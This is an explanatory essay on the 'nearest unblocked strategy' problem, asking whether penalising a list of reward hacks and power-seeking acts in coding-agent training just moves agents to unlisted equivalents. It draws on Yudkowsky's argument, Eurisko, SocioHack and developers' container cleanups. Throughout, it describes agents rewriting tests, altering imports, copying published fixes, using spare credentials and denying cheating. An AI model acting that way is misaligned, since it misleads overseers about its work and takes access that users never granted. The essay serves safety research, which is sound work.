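# Nearest unblocked strategies: what happens when AI training penalizes a list of power-seeking behaviors

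## How agents are trained on outcomes, and what a listed penalty adds

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task and updating it to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. AI developers now use it to train agents, which are language models that work on a computer by running commands, editing files and reading the results. The score usually depends on the end result, so if the software passes its tests, the attempt counts as a success whatever the agent did along the way.

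Agents sometimes get a passing result in a way nobody intended, such as by rewriting the tests. A developer can list such violations and subtract reward whenever an attempt contains one. Training may then settle on a similar act that the list omits, which the AI safety literature calls the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. Judging this risk requires knowing how scores change a model and what an agent can reach while it trains.

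### Policies, rollouts and updates

A language model writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words), giving each possible next token a probability. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Ordinary code called a harness runs around the model and turns it into an agent. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the loop that a harness runs. The harness sends the model the task and a set of tools. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the history and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool. One complete attempt, from the prompt to the final score, is called a rollout.

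The score for the end result is the outcome reward. In the software engineering setup of *VerlTool* (2025), a framework for training agents that use tools, it takes only two values:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the run ends normally and all tests pass} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Developers usually sample several rollouts of the same task and compare them. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the general shape of the update, which for a score on the whole rollout comes to:

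$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, and $a_t$ for the action it took in situation $s_t$. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The multiplier $A$, the advantage, is the rollout's reward minus a baseline, commonly the average reward of the rollouts in the group. If three of eight rollouts pass, the average is 0.375, so each passing rollout has an advantage of +0.625 and each failing one −0.375. The update makes the actions in the passing rollouts more likely and those in the failing rollouts less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for this kind of training, also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of the step but not its direction. If all eight rollouts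 score the same, every advantage is zero and the task doesn't change the policy.

Algorithms with no separate model to estimate each step's value give every token in the rollout the same advantage, or credit for the outcome. The standard methods that *ARCA* (2026) starts from work this way. For example, an agent may take sixty steps to fix a bug. Most are ordinary debugging, but one opens a file of passwords and contributes nothing to the fix. If the tests pass, the update makes all sixty steps more likely, including that one.

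### The environment, the grader and reward hacking

The basic parts of a training environment are a task, a set of actions the model can take, and a grader that assigns a score, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that interviewed people who build and use these environments. The grader is typically automated, such as a unit test. Coding agents usually work in a container, an isolated file system with its own programs, and existing pipelines typically create one for each task (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, *SWE-MiniSandbox*, 2026). The tasks often come from real projects. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes taking pull requests (proposed code changes) from GitHub and splitting each one into the buggy code, the fix, and the tests that distinguish the two.

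The agent has broad access inside the container. *FrogNano* (2026), a small coding agent, is given only a written description of the bug, along with tools to read, write and search files, an unrestricted command line, and a working network connection. At the end, the harness discards the agent's changes to test files, runs hidden tests, and gives a reward of 1 only if all of them pass. Developers cannot simply remove this access, because an honest programmer also needs the command line, as well as the network to install packages and read documentation.

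Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. The working definition in *FrogNano* also includes obtaining the answer through a channel that the evaluation intends to keep hidden, and subverting the measurement itself. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, saw all of this in frontier models from several developers. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) includes cases where models modified tests or scoring code, or gained access to an existing answer that the grader used. The models disavowed cheating when METR asked about it, so ignorance of what users wanted does not explain the behavior. A simpler explanation is that a rollout that fixes the bug and one that disables the check both score 1, so the update treats them alike.

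A listed penalty changes the score so that it no longer does. Reward becomes

$$R' = R - \lambda V$$

where $V$ is 1 if the rollout contains an action on the list and 0 if it does not, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. Developers already subtract reward for simpler faults. The Qwen Team, for instance, penalized rollouts that ran past the maximum number of turns, and tool calls in a broken format. For violations, the natural form is a rule about acts. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) contains a typical one, which the experimenters used as an instruction and as a measure: the agent must not modify, delete or narrow the test assertions, whatever the outcome, while reading the test files is allowed. Such a rule is cheap to enforce, since a program can compare the files before and after. It also counts as violations some episodes in which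 the agent edited the tests and still produced a correct answer.

### A bug, and a list with two entries

In the running example, a developer trains an agent to fix a bug in an open-source library. The container holds the code, the test files, and an admin credential that someone left in a configuration file during setup. With admin rights, the agent could change the test runner's settings so that failing tests no longer run. Honest work succeeds in 35% of rollouts. The developer's list subtracts 1 point for editing the test files and 1 point for using the admin credential. A rollout that passes by either act therefore scores 0, while honest work averages 0.35.

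The list leaves other routes open:

- The agent can change what the tests import. The test files stay exactly as they were, but a helper module that they load now returns whatever value they expect.
- The agent can recover the published fix. The project's maintainers repaired this bug long ago, and a copy of their repair may survive in leftover version history, an installed package or a cache.
- The agent can use a service account, an account that exists for some automated program, with the same rights as the admin credential under another name.

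Any of these actions that passes the tests nearly every time scores close to 1. Each is an unlisted equivalent, meaning an action that is not on the list but gains the same advantage as a listed one.

The recovery of published fixes is the best documented of the three. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a policy that tended, during reinforcement learning, to look up later versions of the code, which were still in the unprocessed container images. The Qwen Team, training a different model, had removed the obvious leftovers in advance, but in later stages of training its agents found new ways to get the same information, such as reconnecting the local copy of the project to GitHub or downloading it again. The team then blocked every tool call that combined a link to the repository with a network command, and reports from manual inspection that the hacking effectively disappeared.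 A penalty would only have lowered the reward for such calls, but the agents' search for new routes after the first was closed is what the worry about nearest unblocked strategies predicts.

Gui tested trained models on 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, in a sandbox from which he had removed the projects' later history. Nearly every model tried to recover the answer anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks and typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in leaky training environments. His transcripts cannot confirm that because they only show the models' behavior after training, but the link with difficulty fits the arithmetic of the example, where a lower honest success rate makes a reliable shortcut more valuable.

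### When a shortcut counts as power-seeking

Power-seeking behavior here means gaining access, privileges, resources or control that the task did not grant or need. The term describes what an agent does, whatever its motives. Much reward hacking is not power-seeking. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, an agent can hardcode the answers to the test cases into its own solution file. The resulting program is useless, but the agent has gained no access. A judge's checklist in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) covers similar scoring tricks, such as code that detects a specific test input and returns the expected output.

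Using the admin credential is different because its rights extend well beyond the bug. Editing the tests, or replacing what they import, removes an obstacle that would have stopped a bad fix. Recovering the published fix is a more borderline case. It gains information, and its seriousness depends on where the agent looks. Gui grades such attempts by how far they depart from what an engineer could legitimately access, and ranks searches of the whole disk as the most serious. He points out that on a developer's own workstation, the same searches would reach the home directory, other projects and credentials.

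The service account raises a further difficulty because the agent may well have permission to use it even when the task doesn't require it. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent should use the lowest level of authority its task requires, but access controls determine only what it may use, as *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) explains. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) measures the excess authority along six dimensions, including write access, secrets and persistence. The excess also appears without any reward for cheating. According to *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), powerful tools often require fewer arguments than restricted ones, so the easiest call is the one with the most authority.

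A habit of looking for credentials can do damage anywhere the agent later works, while a scoring trick mainly harms the product. The rest of the discussion therefore focuses on shortcuts that gain access or remove a check.

### Countdown-Code

The smallest documented case of these dynamics is an arithmetic puzzle in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The language model receives two files. The first, solution.py, holds some numbers, a target and an empty slot for an expression that must reach the target using each number once. The second, test.py, holds the function that checks the expression. The model returns both files, so it can change either. Training uses a proxy reward, which is 1 if the returned test passes, plus a small reward for format. The experimenters keep the true reward, which is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle, for measurement. A rollout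 with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 is a hack, so they can identify hacks without judging intent.

With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to hack. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, o4-mini, 1.2% of which happened to contain hacks. After this fine-tuning, several of them hacked at high rates once reinforcement learning began. Qwen2.5-7B reached a hack rate of 96.3% in the final evaluation (85.0% with more random sampling), but Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, stayed near zero under the same treatment.

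The hacking models cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote test.py so that the check returned True. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack by reinforcement learning alone and did so in 60.7% of rollouts, changed the target in solution.py and never edited the tests. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, it wrote 96+83+6−10 and set the target to 175. A rule against editing the test files would have caught almost all of the 7B model's hacks but none of the 3B model's.

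Khalifa and colleagues also tried two instructions in the training prompt to stop the 7B model from hacking. The milder one told the model not to modify test.py or its checking function, and to work only on the expression. The stricter one also banned any trick to get around the checks and warned that such attempts would invalidate the solution. Both pushed hacking below 20%, and did so faster than penalties. But the true reward stayed near 40% under the milder instruction and fell to zero under the stricter one, where the model stopped cheating but didn't solve the puzzles either. The low hack rate alone would have suggested success. Instructions also don't reliably reduce hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the AI safety research institute MIRI, includes a prompt comparison in which models hacked 80% of the time under the original wording and 95% when the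 prompt asked for methods that the task's designer likely intended.

Penalties did better in Countdown-Code. When a hacked pass earned 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 instead of 1, hacking again fell below 20%, and the true reward recovered and kept rising. Only removing the hacked examples before fine-tuning did better, with a true reward of about 0.78. The benefit of the penalty carried over to HumanEval, another programming benchmark, where the usual hack is to hardcode the visible test answers. The 7B model's hack rate there was 0.38 after training without a penalty and 0.15 after training with the largest penalty. The rate was 0.03 before any of this training, so the penalty may have done more to limit how much cheating the model learned than to teach it to avoid cheating.

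Unlike the list in the bug-fix example, this penalty covered every possible hack. Every hack in Countdown-Code requires tampering with one of two files, so a simple file comparison catches them all, including the rewritten test and the altered target. Nobody has such a complete check for a real computer, and the developer with the two-entry list has penalized only the routes that came to mind. Training will make those two routes less likely. It is an open question whether it will also make the altered import, the recovered fix and the service account less likely, or make them more likely.

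## The original argument: an agent that searches for the best permitted option

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and co-founder of MIRI, gave an early answer for an agent simpler than a trained language model. His agent has an explicit goal, scores every option it can conceive of against that goal, and takes the best one. If the best option is X and a developer adds a penalty meant to exclude X, the agent may next choose whatever most resembles X without triggering the penalty. Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Nearest unblocked strategy* develops this argument through a thought experiment about happiness.

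### Patching a goal of human happiness

In Yudkowsky's example, programmers give an AI the goal of producing human happiness, defined over states of human brains. To keep the focus on patching, he assumes that the programmers instill the goal successfully, see the AI's plans before it acts, and can edit the goal. At first the AI organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers then make it more capable, so it can conceive of more plans, and the highest-scoring plan becomes giving people heroin. As a first patch, they subtract 100 points for that.

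| What the programmers penalize | Highest-scoring plan afterwards |
|---|---|
| The AI administering heroin | Administer cocaine |
| Administering any drug on the official schedule of prohibited drugs | Research a new happiness drug that is not on the schedule |
| The AI forcibly administering any psychoactive drug | Build a separate machine that administers heroin |
| Any machine forcibly administering heroin | Pay humans to administer it |
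| Anyone administering happiness drugs to people against their will | Run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily |
| AIs persuading humans to use drugs | Help landladies take out the garbage |

All seems well after the last patch, but the AI keeps getting smarter, and eventually the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. It then thinks of altering human brains so that they produce extreme levels of their own opiates, then caring for the twitching bodies.

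Every patch in the table does what the programmers wrote it to do. Broader patches last longer but start to forbid good things, so the programmers have to word the fifth one to keep the AI from trying to shut down the better parts of psychiatric hospitals. The quiet period after the sixth patch is misleading because the AI just hasn't thought of the next option yet. Yudkowsky grants that the story might end harmlessly if the AI kept checking new plans with its users and accepting edits, though he wouldn't want to rely on that. The story ends in catastrophe only because the programmers lose control, but the cycle of patches would happen even if they kept it.

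### The argument as an optimization problem

Let $A_i$ be the set of options that the agent can conceive of at stage $i$, and $U_i$ the function that scores them. The agent picks

$$X_i = \arg\max_{x \in A_i} U_i(x)$$

The humans find $X_i$ undesirable, so they write a penalty $P_i$ that is positive for the options it covers and zero for all others:

$$U_{i+1}(x) = U_i(x) - P_i(x)$$

With the same options, the agent now settles on a new choice $X_i^*$, which looks acceptable. Then the set of options grows to $A_{i+1}$, and the agent picks

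$$X_{i+1} = \arg\max_{x \in A_{i+1}} U_{i+1}(x)$$

The problem returns if the larger set contains a bad option that the penalty doesn't cover and that scores higher than $X_i^*$. This condition is easy to meet because the new option can score well below the original $X_i$.

The formulas don't require $X_{i+1}$ to resemble $X_i$, but Yudkowsky expects a close resemblance because options similar to $X_i$ tend to share whatever made it score well.

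In the bug-fix example, suppose the agent chooses by expected reward and the shortcuts pass the tests at the rates below, which are invented for illustration. The first two shortcuts are on the developer's list, so each carries a 1-point penalty.

| Option | Expected reward | After the listed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the test files | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| Use the admin credential | 0.97 | −0.03 |
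| Change what the tests import | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Use the service account | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Fix the bug honestly | 0.35 | 0.35 |

A weaker agent that can think of only the two listed shortcuts and honest work edits the test files when there is no penalty. With the penalty, it does honest work for 0.35, and the developer concludes that the list has solved the problem. A more capable agent also thinks of the altered import and the service account. It changes what the tests import and gets only 0.02 less than it would from the original shortcut. If the developer adds the import to the list, the agent moves to the service account for 0.95. The third entry has made the behavior worse in one respect, because the agent has gone from disabling a check to using access that the task didn't need.

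The size of the penalty hardly matters. Any penalty above 0.63 makes editing the tests score lower than honest work, and raising it from 1 to 1,000 has no effect because the agent already won't choose the listed options. Improving the agent's honest work helps only if it then scores higher than the best remaining shortcut. If its honest success rate rose to 0.90, an agent that always picks the highest-scoring option would still choose the altered import, which scores 0.96.

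### Three preconditions

Yudkowsky expects this pattern only under three conditions. First, the agent must choose actions for their consequences, or run some other search in which a similar option can satisfy the same criterion once X is blocked. A fixed script that overwrites a test file doesn't meet this condition, because if someone deletes the line that overwrites the file, the script won't find another way to pass the tests. It is harder to say whether a language model shaped by reinforcement learning is more like the script or the searching agent, and the answer depends on what the training updates do to the model.

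The second condition is a rich domain, where the options near X are so many and so complicated that nobody can be sure of having described them all. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet this condition. If an agent's goal penalizes playing in the center, anyone can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square can fully replace the center, which lies on four of the eight winning lines, while each corner lies on three and each edge square on two. Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle where every hack requires tampering with one of two files, is similarly simple, and a penalty covering both files worked fairly well there. A container with a command line and a network connection is much closer to Yudkowsky's real world, where ruling out heroin very likely leaves another chemical or trick that does the same thing.

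The third condition is that nobody can specify exactly what is valuable in the domain. Chess doesn't meet this condition. Nobody could list all the good moves, but the rules define exactly which final positions count as wins. However hard a chess program searches, whatever it finds will be good play, and its programmers don't need to patch the definition of winning. The bug-fix task has no such definition. Passing the tests is only a stand-in for fixing the bug, and no program can compute whether the agent took more access than it needed.

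In a variation on the chess case, Yudkowsky imagines an early program that plays badly and, for some strange reason, keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If its programmers banned that move, the program could easily start moving the queen to the left edge instead. Although the program's definition of winning is exact, the ban doesn't fix the flaw that produces the bad move.

### Why a few bad examples do not define the rest

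Instead of writing patches forever, designers could show the agent several bad options and let it infer the general rule. Yudkowsky's objection starts from the complexity of value, the thesis that what people care about has no short description. He compares it with the word "poisonous", which people use as a single, simple scale even though the boundary between poisonous and nonpoisonous molecules is extremely irregular in terms of molecular biology.

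A request for something "but not the weird low-value kind" also compresses a complex concept into a few words. If the agent's concept of "low-value" covered everything of low value, that one instruction would block every bad option and nobody would need a list. If the agent lacks the concept, a handful of labeled examples is unlikely to specify all the dimensions that matter, so gaps reappear each time the set of options grows. Because the instruction feels simple to people, an agent that keeps returning with new weird versions seems perverse to them.

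The two entries on the bug-fix list show how little examples can settle. An agent could explain both labels with at least three rules:

- Don't write to the test files or open the configuration file that holds the credential.
- Don't edit tests or use any account with admin-level rights.
- Don't do anything that stops the tests from checking the fix.

The first rule permits both the altered import and the service account. The second forbids the service account but permits the import. The third forbids both when the agent uses them to get a bad fix past the tests. All three rules fit the developer's examples equally well, so what the agent does next depends on which rule it most naturally learns.

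This part of the argument depends most on the kind of agent. Yudkowsky assumed a goal that programmers must spell out, whereas a language model has trained on a great deal of human writing about cheating and trespassing before anyone penalizes it. The irregular boundary in molecule-space doesn't show that such a model would fail to learn the human category. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, proposed that an agent could learn from the patches themselves. Yudkowsky concluded that an agent should work within a space of approved strategies instead of being allowed any strategy that isn't on a blacklist.

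### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed with most of this in the comments on the Arbital page but drew a different lesson. He thought that a system built to maximize something, with an ad hoc penalty to rule out some bad solutions, looked "totally doomed", and that people were therefore unlikely to build one. In his view, a design that suffers from the nearest unblocked strategy problem probably fails for many other reasons, so the problem is an argument against giving an AI any explicit, directly defined goal. "Do X but not Y" is only one of many crude stand-ins for what people value, and he found the others no more promising. He suggested that AI researchers who dismiss the problem may mean that advanced systems won't pursue explicit goals.

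Yudkowsky replied that he had trouble finding a proposition on which he and Christiano clearly disagreed. His best guess was that they disagreed about whether the advanced agents that matter will choose from a rich space of options by consequences, or by maximizing anything. He expected that they would, and he expected Christiano to say no and point to approval agents, Christiano's proposal for systems that choose actions according to how much a human overseer would approve of them. Yudkowsky bet that these would also turn into maximizers once someone worked out the architecture in more detail.

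The way agents have been trained since then doesn't fully fit either position. The reward $R - \lambda V$ has the form that Christiano thought people were unlikely to build, a score minus an ad hoc penalty. However, the training process optimizes this score, and the trained model need not have it as a goal or use it to compare options when it acts. Christiano's point leaves open whether a crude score used only during training can cause the problem.

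### Eurisko and the changing rules of a wargame

A program from the early 1980s came close to Yudkowsky's searching agent. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, used his program Eurisko to design fleets for a tournament of the Traveller wargame, in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on warships. *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper, describes how the program simulated battles between fleets, looked for what distinguished the winner from the loser, and turned the difference into new design rules. The program started with about twenty large ships, close to what the game's designers had computed to be optimal and to what most human players brought. It ended with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. This fleet won the 1981 tournament.

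Much of its strength came from quirks in the rules. For instance, a hit on the crew cut the number of crew members to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Eurisko also included a tiny ship that was almost impossible to hit. If the fleet was losing, this ship could hold the front line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle would effectively start again.

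The organizers changed the rules to get rid of these features, for example by banning the repair of damaged ships, which made the unhittable ship nearly worthless. Housman (1982), who drafted further modifications after the first season, pointed out that missiles weighed nothing under the existing rules. Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet. Most of its 1981 ships had been slow and heavily armored, while most of the new ones were very fast and had no armor. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, quotes Lenat as saying that the organizers had announced the final rules only a week or so before the event. After his second win they asked him not to come back, and said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983.

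Rule changes closed the known exploits, but the search found others that were just as good. The new fleet looked nearly the opposite of the old one, so "nearest" describes its appearance poorly. Both fleets won by exploiting gaps in the rules, but a ban on anything that looked like the 1981 fleet would have missed its successor. The game was like chess for Lenat, who only wanted to win, but not for the organizers, who wanted sensible fleets and couldn't define them in a hundred pages of rules.

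These results come from Eurisko working with a human partner. Lenat reviewed the runs about every twelve hours of machine time, removed design rules he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with 60% of the 1981 win and Eurisko with 40%. Some of the general design rules the program learned in the first year still applied in the second, which helped it adapt quickly.

### SocioHack: patching simulated regulations

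Yudkowsky gave human law as an example of the problem occurring in practice. When lawmakers ban a profitable scheme, he observed, the result is very often a similar scheme that barely complies with the letter of the law. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning leads language models to do the same. Its benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations as they stood before lawmakers closed known loopholes. Another 20 are synthetic systems with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those same systems into invented worlds.

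The model receives the text of the regulation, the scoring rules and a list of patches, and writes a plan in ordinary language. A second language model, which the experimenters don't train, acts as the simulator. It translates the plan into actions from a fixed menu, works out the consequences under fixed rules and computes a score. The first model never receives the menu or the simulator's rules. A plan that violates a patch gets zero reward. Any other valid plan gets 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank within its group of six. After each round, the system adds a new written patch to the list for every successful exploit. The standard run has ten rounds, or 60 plans for each rule system.

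This is a blacklist that grows automatically, as in the happiness example. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but on the 32 historical systems its plans exploited 61.25% of the loopholes that real authorities had later closed, and 90.85% of the strategies it found matched one of the authorities' amendments.

One of the rule systems rewards a traveler for reaching a destination as cheaply as possible. The trained model proposed buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and leaving the plane at the stopover. It recommended carry-on luggage only, because airlines send checked bags to the final destination. It also advised against linking a frequent flyer account, which could help the airline detect skipped flights. This plan matched nine of the ten amendments in the historical record.

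The headline figure alone doesn't show how much of this came from training. Liu and colleagues sampled 60 plans from the untrained model in a single pass, with no feedback from patches, and those plans covered 53.75% of the historical loopholes. Training added 7.5 percentage points to that. Prompting the model repeatedly with the growing list, without training it on the results, reached 42.81%. The historical loopholes are public knowledge, so the model may have read about many of them. On the fictional systems, the trained model found 52.10% of the planted loopholes, compared with 60.60% for single-pass sampling. Training did seem to make the search better at getting past patches. When the researchers pooled strategies from all methods and closed the most common loophole in each round, those from the trained model survived much longer than those from an evolutionary search.

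The scoring rules subtract points for bad outcomes, such as 100 points when a platform suspends the user's account. Liu and colleagues multiplied these deductions by factors from 0 to 20. Higher factors delayed the first successful loophole, but the share of loopholes found over the whole run stayed roughly flat. This is probably because, as in the bug-fix table, a plan that avoids the suspension loses no points however large the deduction is.

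The experimenters also extended five of the historical systems from 10 to 100 rounds. In the one based on US drug patent law, the model found 64 distinct loopholes while the list grew to 58 patches. The early patches came in an order similar to the real history. The first stopped drug companies from stacking several 30-month delays on a generic competitor, a change Congress made in 2003. The next patches limited payments to competitors for staying off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches covered tactics that no law restricted as of 2026, though proposed bills would.

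The patches had some effect in these longer runs. Scores peaked within the first dozen or so rounds in three of the five systems, and the pass rate in the last round was zero in four of the five. But the model continued to find new loopholes, and its later plans often kept the same scheme in language that sounded more compliant. Liu and colleagues explain that many of the automatically written patches targeted the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism, so better patches might have been more effective.

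Four other models trained in the same way found between 46% and 52% of the historical loopholes, so the result isn't specific to one model. It does depend on language models as judges, although the judge that matched strategies to amendments agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. More importantly, the policy could read every patch in its prompt and plan around it, whereas a coding agent that loses reward for a listed violation may never see the list and would then have to learn from its scores alone. SocioHack's policies also only wrote plans, and had no files, accounts or network to explore.

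## Why real computing environments offer so many routes to the same advantage

Yudkowsky's argument applies to a coding agent only if the real files, accounts and running programs it works with make its container a rich domain in his sense. Developers who train such agents have published a good deal about what the agents find in these containers.

### Routes as paths through a graph

Security analysts use graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, to trace how an intruder could move through a system. In a graph of an AI agent's options, each point is a state of access, meaning what the agent can read, change and run at that moment. Each link is an action that takes the agent from one state to another. The agent starts with whatever access its setup grants, such as an ordinary user's command line. The advantage, such as a passing score or admin rights, is another point, and a route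 is any chain of links from the start to the advantage.

A list of violations marks some of the links. It suffices only if every route contains at least one marked link, and graph theorists call such a set of links a cut. In the bug-fix example, at least five routes lead to a passing score without the work of finding the bug:

- Edit the test files.
- Use the admin credential to gain admin rights, then change the test runner's settings.
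- Change the helper module that the tests import.
- Find a copy of the published fix and paste it in.
- Use the service account to gain the same rights, then change the test runner's settings.

The developer's two entries block the first two routes but leave three open, so an agent that picks the highest-scoring option still takes a shortcut. Listing two more routes would not prevent this, because the agent needs only one open route.

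However, the second and fifth routes both end with a change to the test runner's settings, so one entry against that change would block both. Menger's theorem in graph theory states that the smallest number of links that must be cut to block every route equals the largest number of routes that share no link. Here that number is four, so four entries can block all five routes. The best links to list are those that many routes share, because listing them also blocks routes through them that nobody has thought of. Every route in the example also passes through the command line, but the developer can't block that because honest work uses it too.

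Zhong, Segal and colleagues audited 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks to see how often such routes exist (*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, 2026). They told three frontier models to pass each task's checks without solving the task, and gave them no access to the checks' code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. The other 84% may have no such route, or only routes these models missed.

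Many of the hackable tasks could be hacked in several independent ways. One task asked the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Some agents installed empty packages with the right names, some started a dummy process that looked like the display server, and others replaced the program that reports the resolutions with one that printed the expected answer. A check that the reporting program is genuine would stop only the last trick.

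Blocking only some routes can still reduce exploits. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a test of tool-using agents, a package of protective measures lowered the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed at about 83%. The best single measure, better protection of the boundary around the grader, reduced exploits by 41.5%, and restricting file access reduced them by 36.9%. If agents could switch freely to another route, one measure alone would have prevented almost no exploits. These agents didn't train against the measures, though, so they had no chance to learn which routes remained.

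### Where the extra routes come from

Some routes differ only superficially, because many commands have the same effect. An agent can change a file with a text editor, a script, a copy command or an installer. A list of penalized commands will miss some of these, but comparing the file before and after catches all of them. Other sources of extra routes are harder to deal with.

Permissions overlap because administrators grant them by role or group, and a role usually includes more permissions than any one job needs. Two accounts with different names can then have the same rights, as the admin credential and the service account do in the example. Reused credentials also create overlap. If one password opens several accounts, a rule that names only one of them leaves the others available.

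Helper services such as package installers, databases and browsers often have access to parts of the system that the agent can't touch, and they act on the agent's requests. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. An agent that goes through one never changes accounts, so a rule about which accounts it may use doesn't apply. Colmenero-Fernandez recreated a reported training case of this kind in *From Training to Escalation* (2026) and concludes that blocked tasks combined with misconfigured systems teach agents to escalate their privileges, but this is an inference from the setup, not the result of a training experiment.

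Finally, building a container can leave copies of the answer behind. Someone has to download the project, compile it, install its dependencies and often run the correct solution once to confirm that the tests pass. Any of these steps can leave the answer in a log, a cache or a build folder. Environments made from real projects also come with version history, which may contain later changes.

### Why the privileged route can also be the easy one

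A route matters more if an agent is likely to stumble on it. According to *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, powerful tools have shorter argument lists than narrow ones, and this makes them easy to stumble on. For example, a narrow email tool may require the account, the folder and the message, while a broad one acts on the whole mailbox. The same paper describes agents that read a request about several items as permission for an operation across all resources, and agents that escalate when an optional feature is missing.

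Suppose an agent gets each argument in a tool call right 90% of the time. A narrow call with four arguments then works about 66% of the time, and a broad call with one argument works 90% of the time. If either call completes the task when it works, outcome-based training rewards the broad call more often. A list of violations won't help unless it includes a tool that the agent has permission to use.

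Much of the evidence for this pattern comes from *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with simulated email, online shopping and file systems. It sorts 174 tools into five levels of privilege, from read-only access to administrative control. Li and colleagues deliberately made the levels overlap and gave the broader tools fewer arguments, to test whether models would show restraint when the broader tools were easier to use. The ten frontier models failed in 75.0% to 97.8% of the cases where the broad tool was more convenient. These results show how models respond when broader tools are more convenient, but not how common this is on real systems. Real administrative commands are sometimes less convenient because they require a password or a confirmation.

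### What two developers found in their own environments

Xiaomi's earlier model had looked up later versions of the code in unprocessed containers, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the same problem at a larger scale. Its table lists five shortcuts from tasks based on real bug reports. Agents installed a newer release of the package and copied the fix, downloaded the current version of a source file, copied the project's whole current repository, or read the discussion of the bug and the changes linked to it. Some only searched for newer releases, a first step toward copying from one.

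All five patterns use the outside network to reach the published fix. A list would need an entry for each pattern and would miss the next variation. Xiaomi instead isolated the containers from the network, which blocks every route that depends on it. It kept the third-party packages each project needs inside the container so that honest work was still possible.

Isolation doesn't remove copies of the solution that are already in the container. Xiaomi therefore deleted build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and caches that could contain the solution, and kept the version history only up to the starting point of each task. It then gave what it calls a hack agent examples of known exploits and told it to look for new ones. The agent found many routes that Xiaomi hadn't seen during training and that its cleanup didn't cover. Xiaomi closed these and ran the agent again, which exposed more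 weaknesses. It repeated this until the agent couldn't find a successful exploit in any environment.

Xiaomi kept checking for hacks during the final training run, and a language-model grader set the reward of confirmed ones to zero. Their share stayed below 2% throughout, but each training step included about 25,000 rollouts, so even 1% would be about 250 hacks per step. Some of the remaining hacks may be grading errors, but Xiaomi expects that a policy may discover shortcuts during training that its screening missed.

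Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report similar leaks in *MACO-RL*, which presents a method for training one agent on several kinds of task at once. The worst were in CodeWorld, an environment where the agent has to build a whole software feature. In one early run, agents copied from an existing implementation in 12.33% of all CodeWorld rollouts and in 42.84% of those that earned a reward. The tasks were hard, and in a screening of about 3,100 of them with eight attempts each, 82% had no successes. If only copying succeeds in a group of eight rollouts, it gets all of the positive credit.

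| Where the answer was | Who reported it | How they closed the route |
|---|---|---|
| Newer releases, current source code and bug discussions online | *MiMo-V2.6* | Isolated the containers from the network |
| Later changes in the version history | Zhang and colleagues | Removed the history that exposed the fix |
| Build folders, caches, installed copies and parallel source folders | Zhang and colleagues | Deleted the leftovers and extra copies |

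Zhang and colleagues also protected the test files by isolating them and restoring the originals before grading. Each of these fixes removes a route, which is more reliable than penalizing its use. But a developer has to find a route before removing or penalizing it, so these cases show how hard it is to write a complete list.

### When repeated listing converges

Repeatedly probing for routes and closing them will eventually leave none to find if the number of routes is finite and the fixes don't open new ones, but in practice the process ends because people stop looking.

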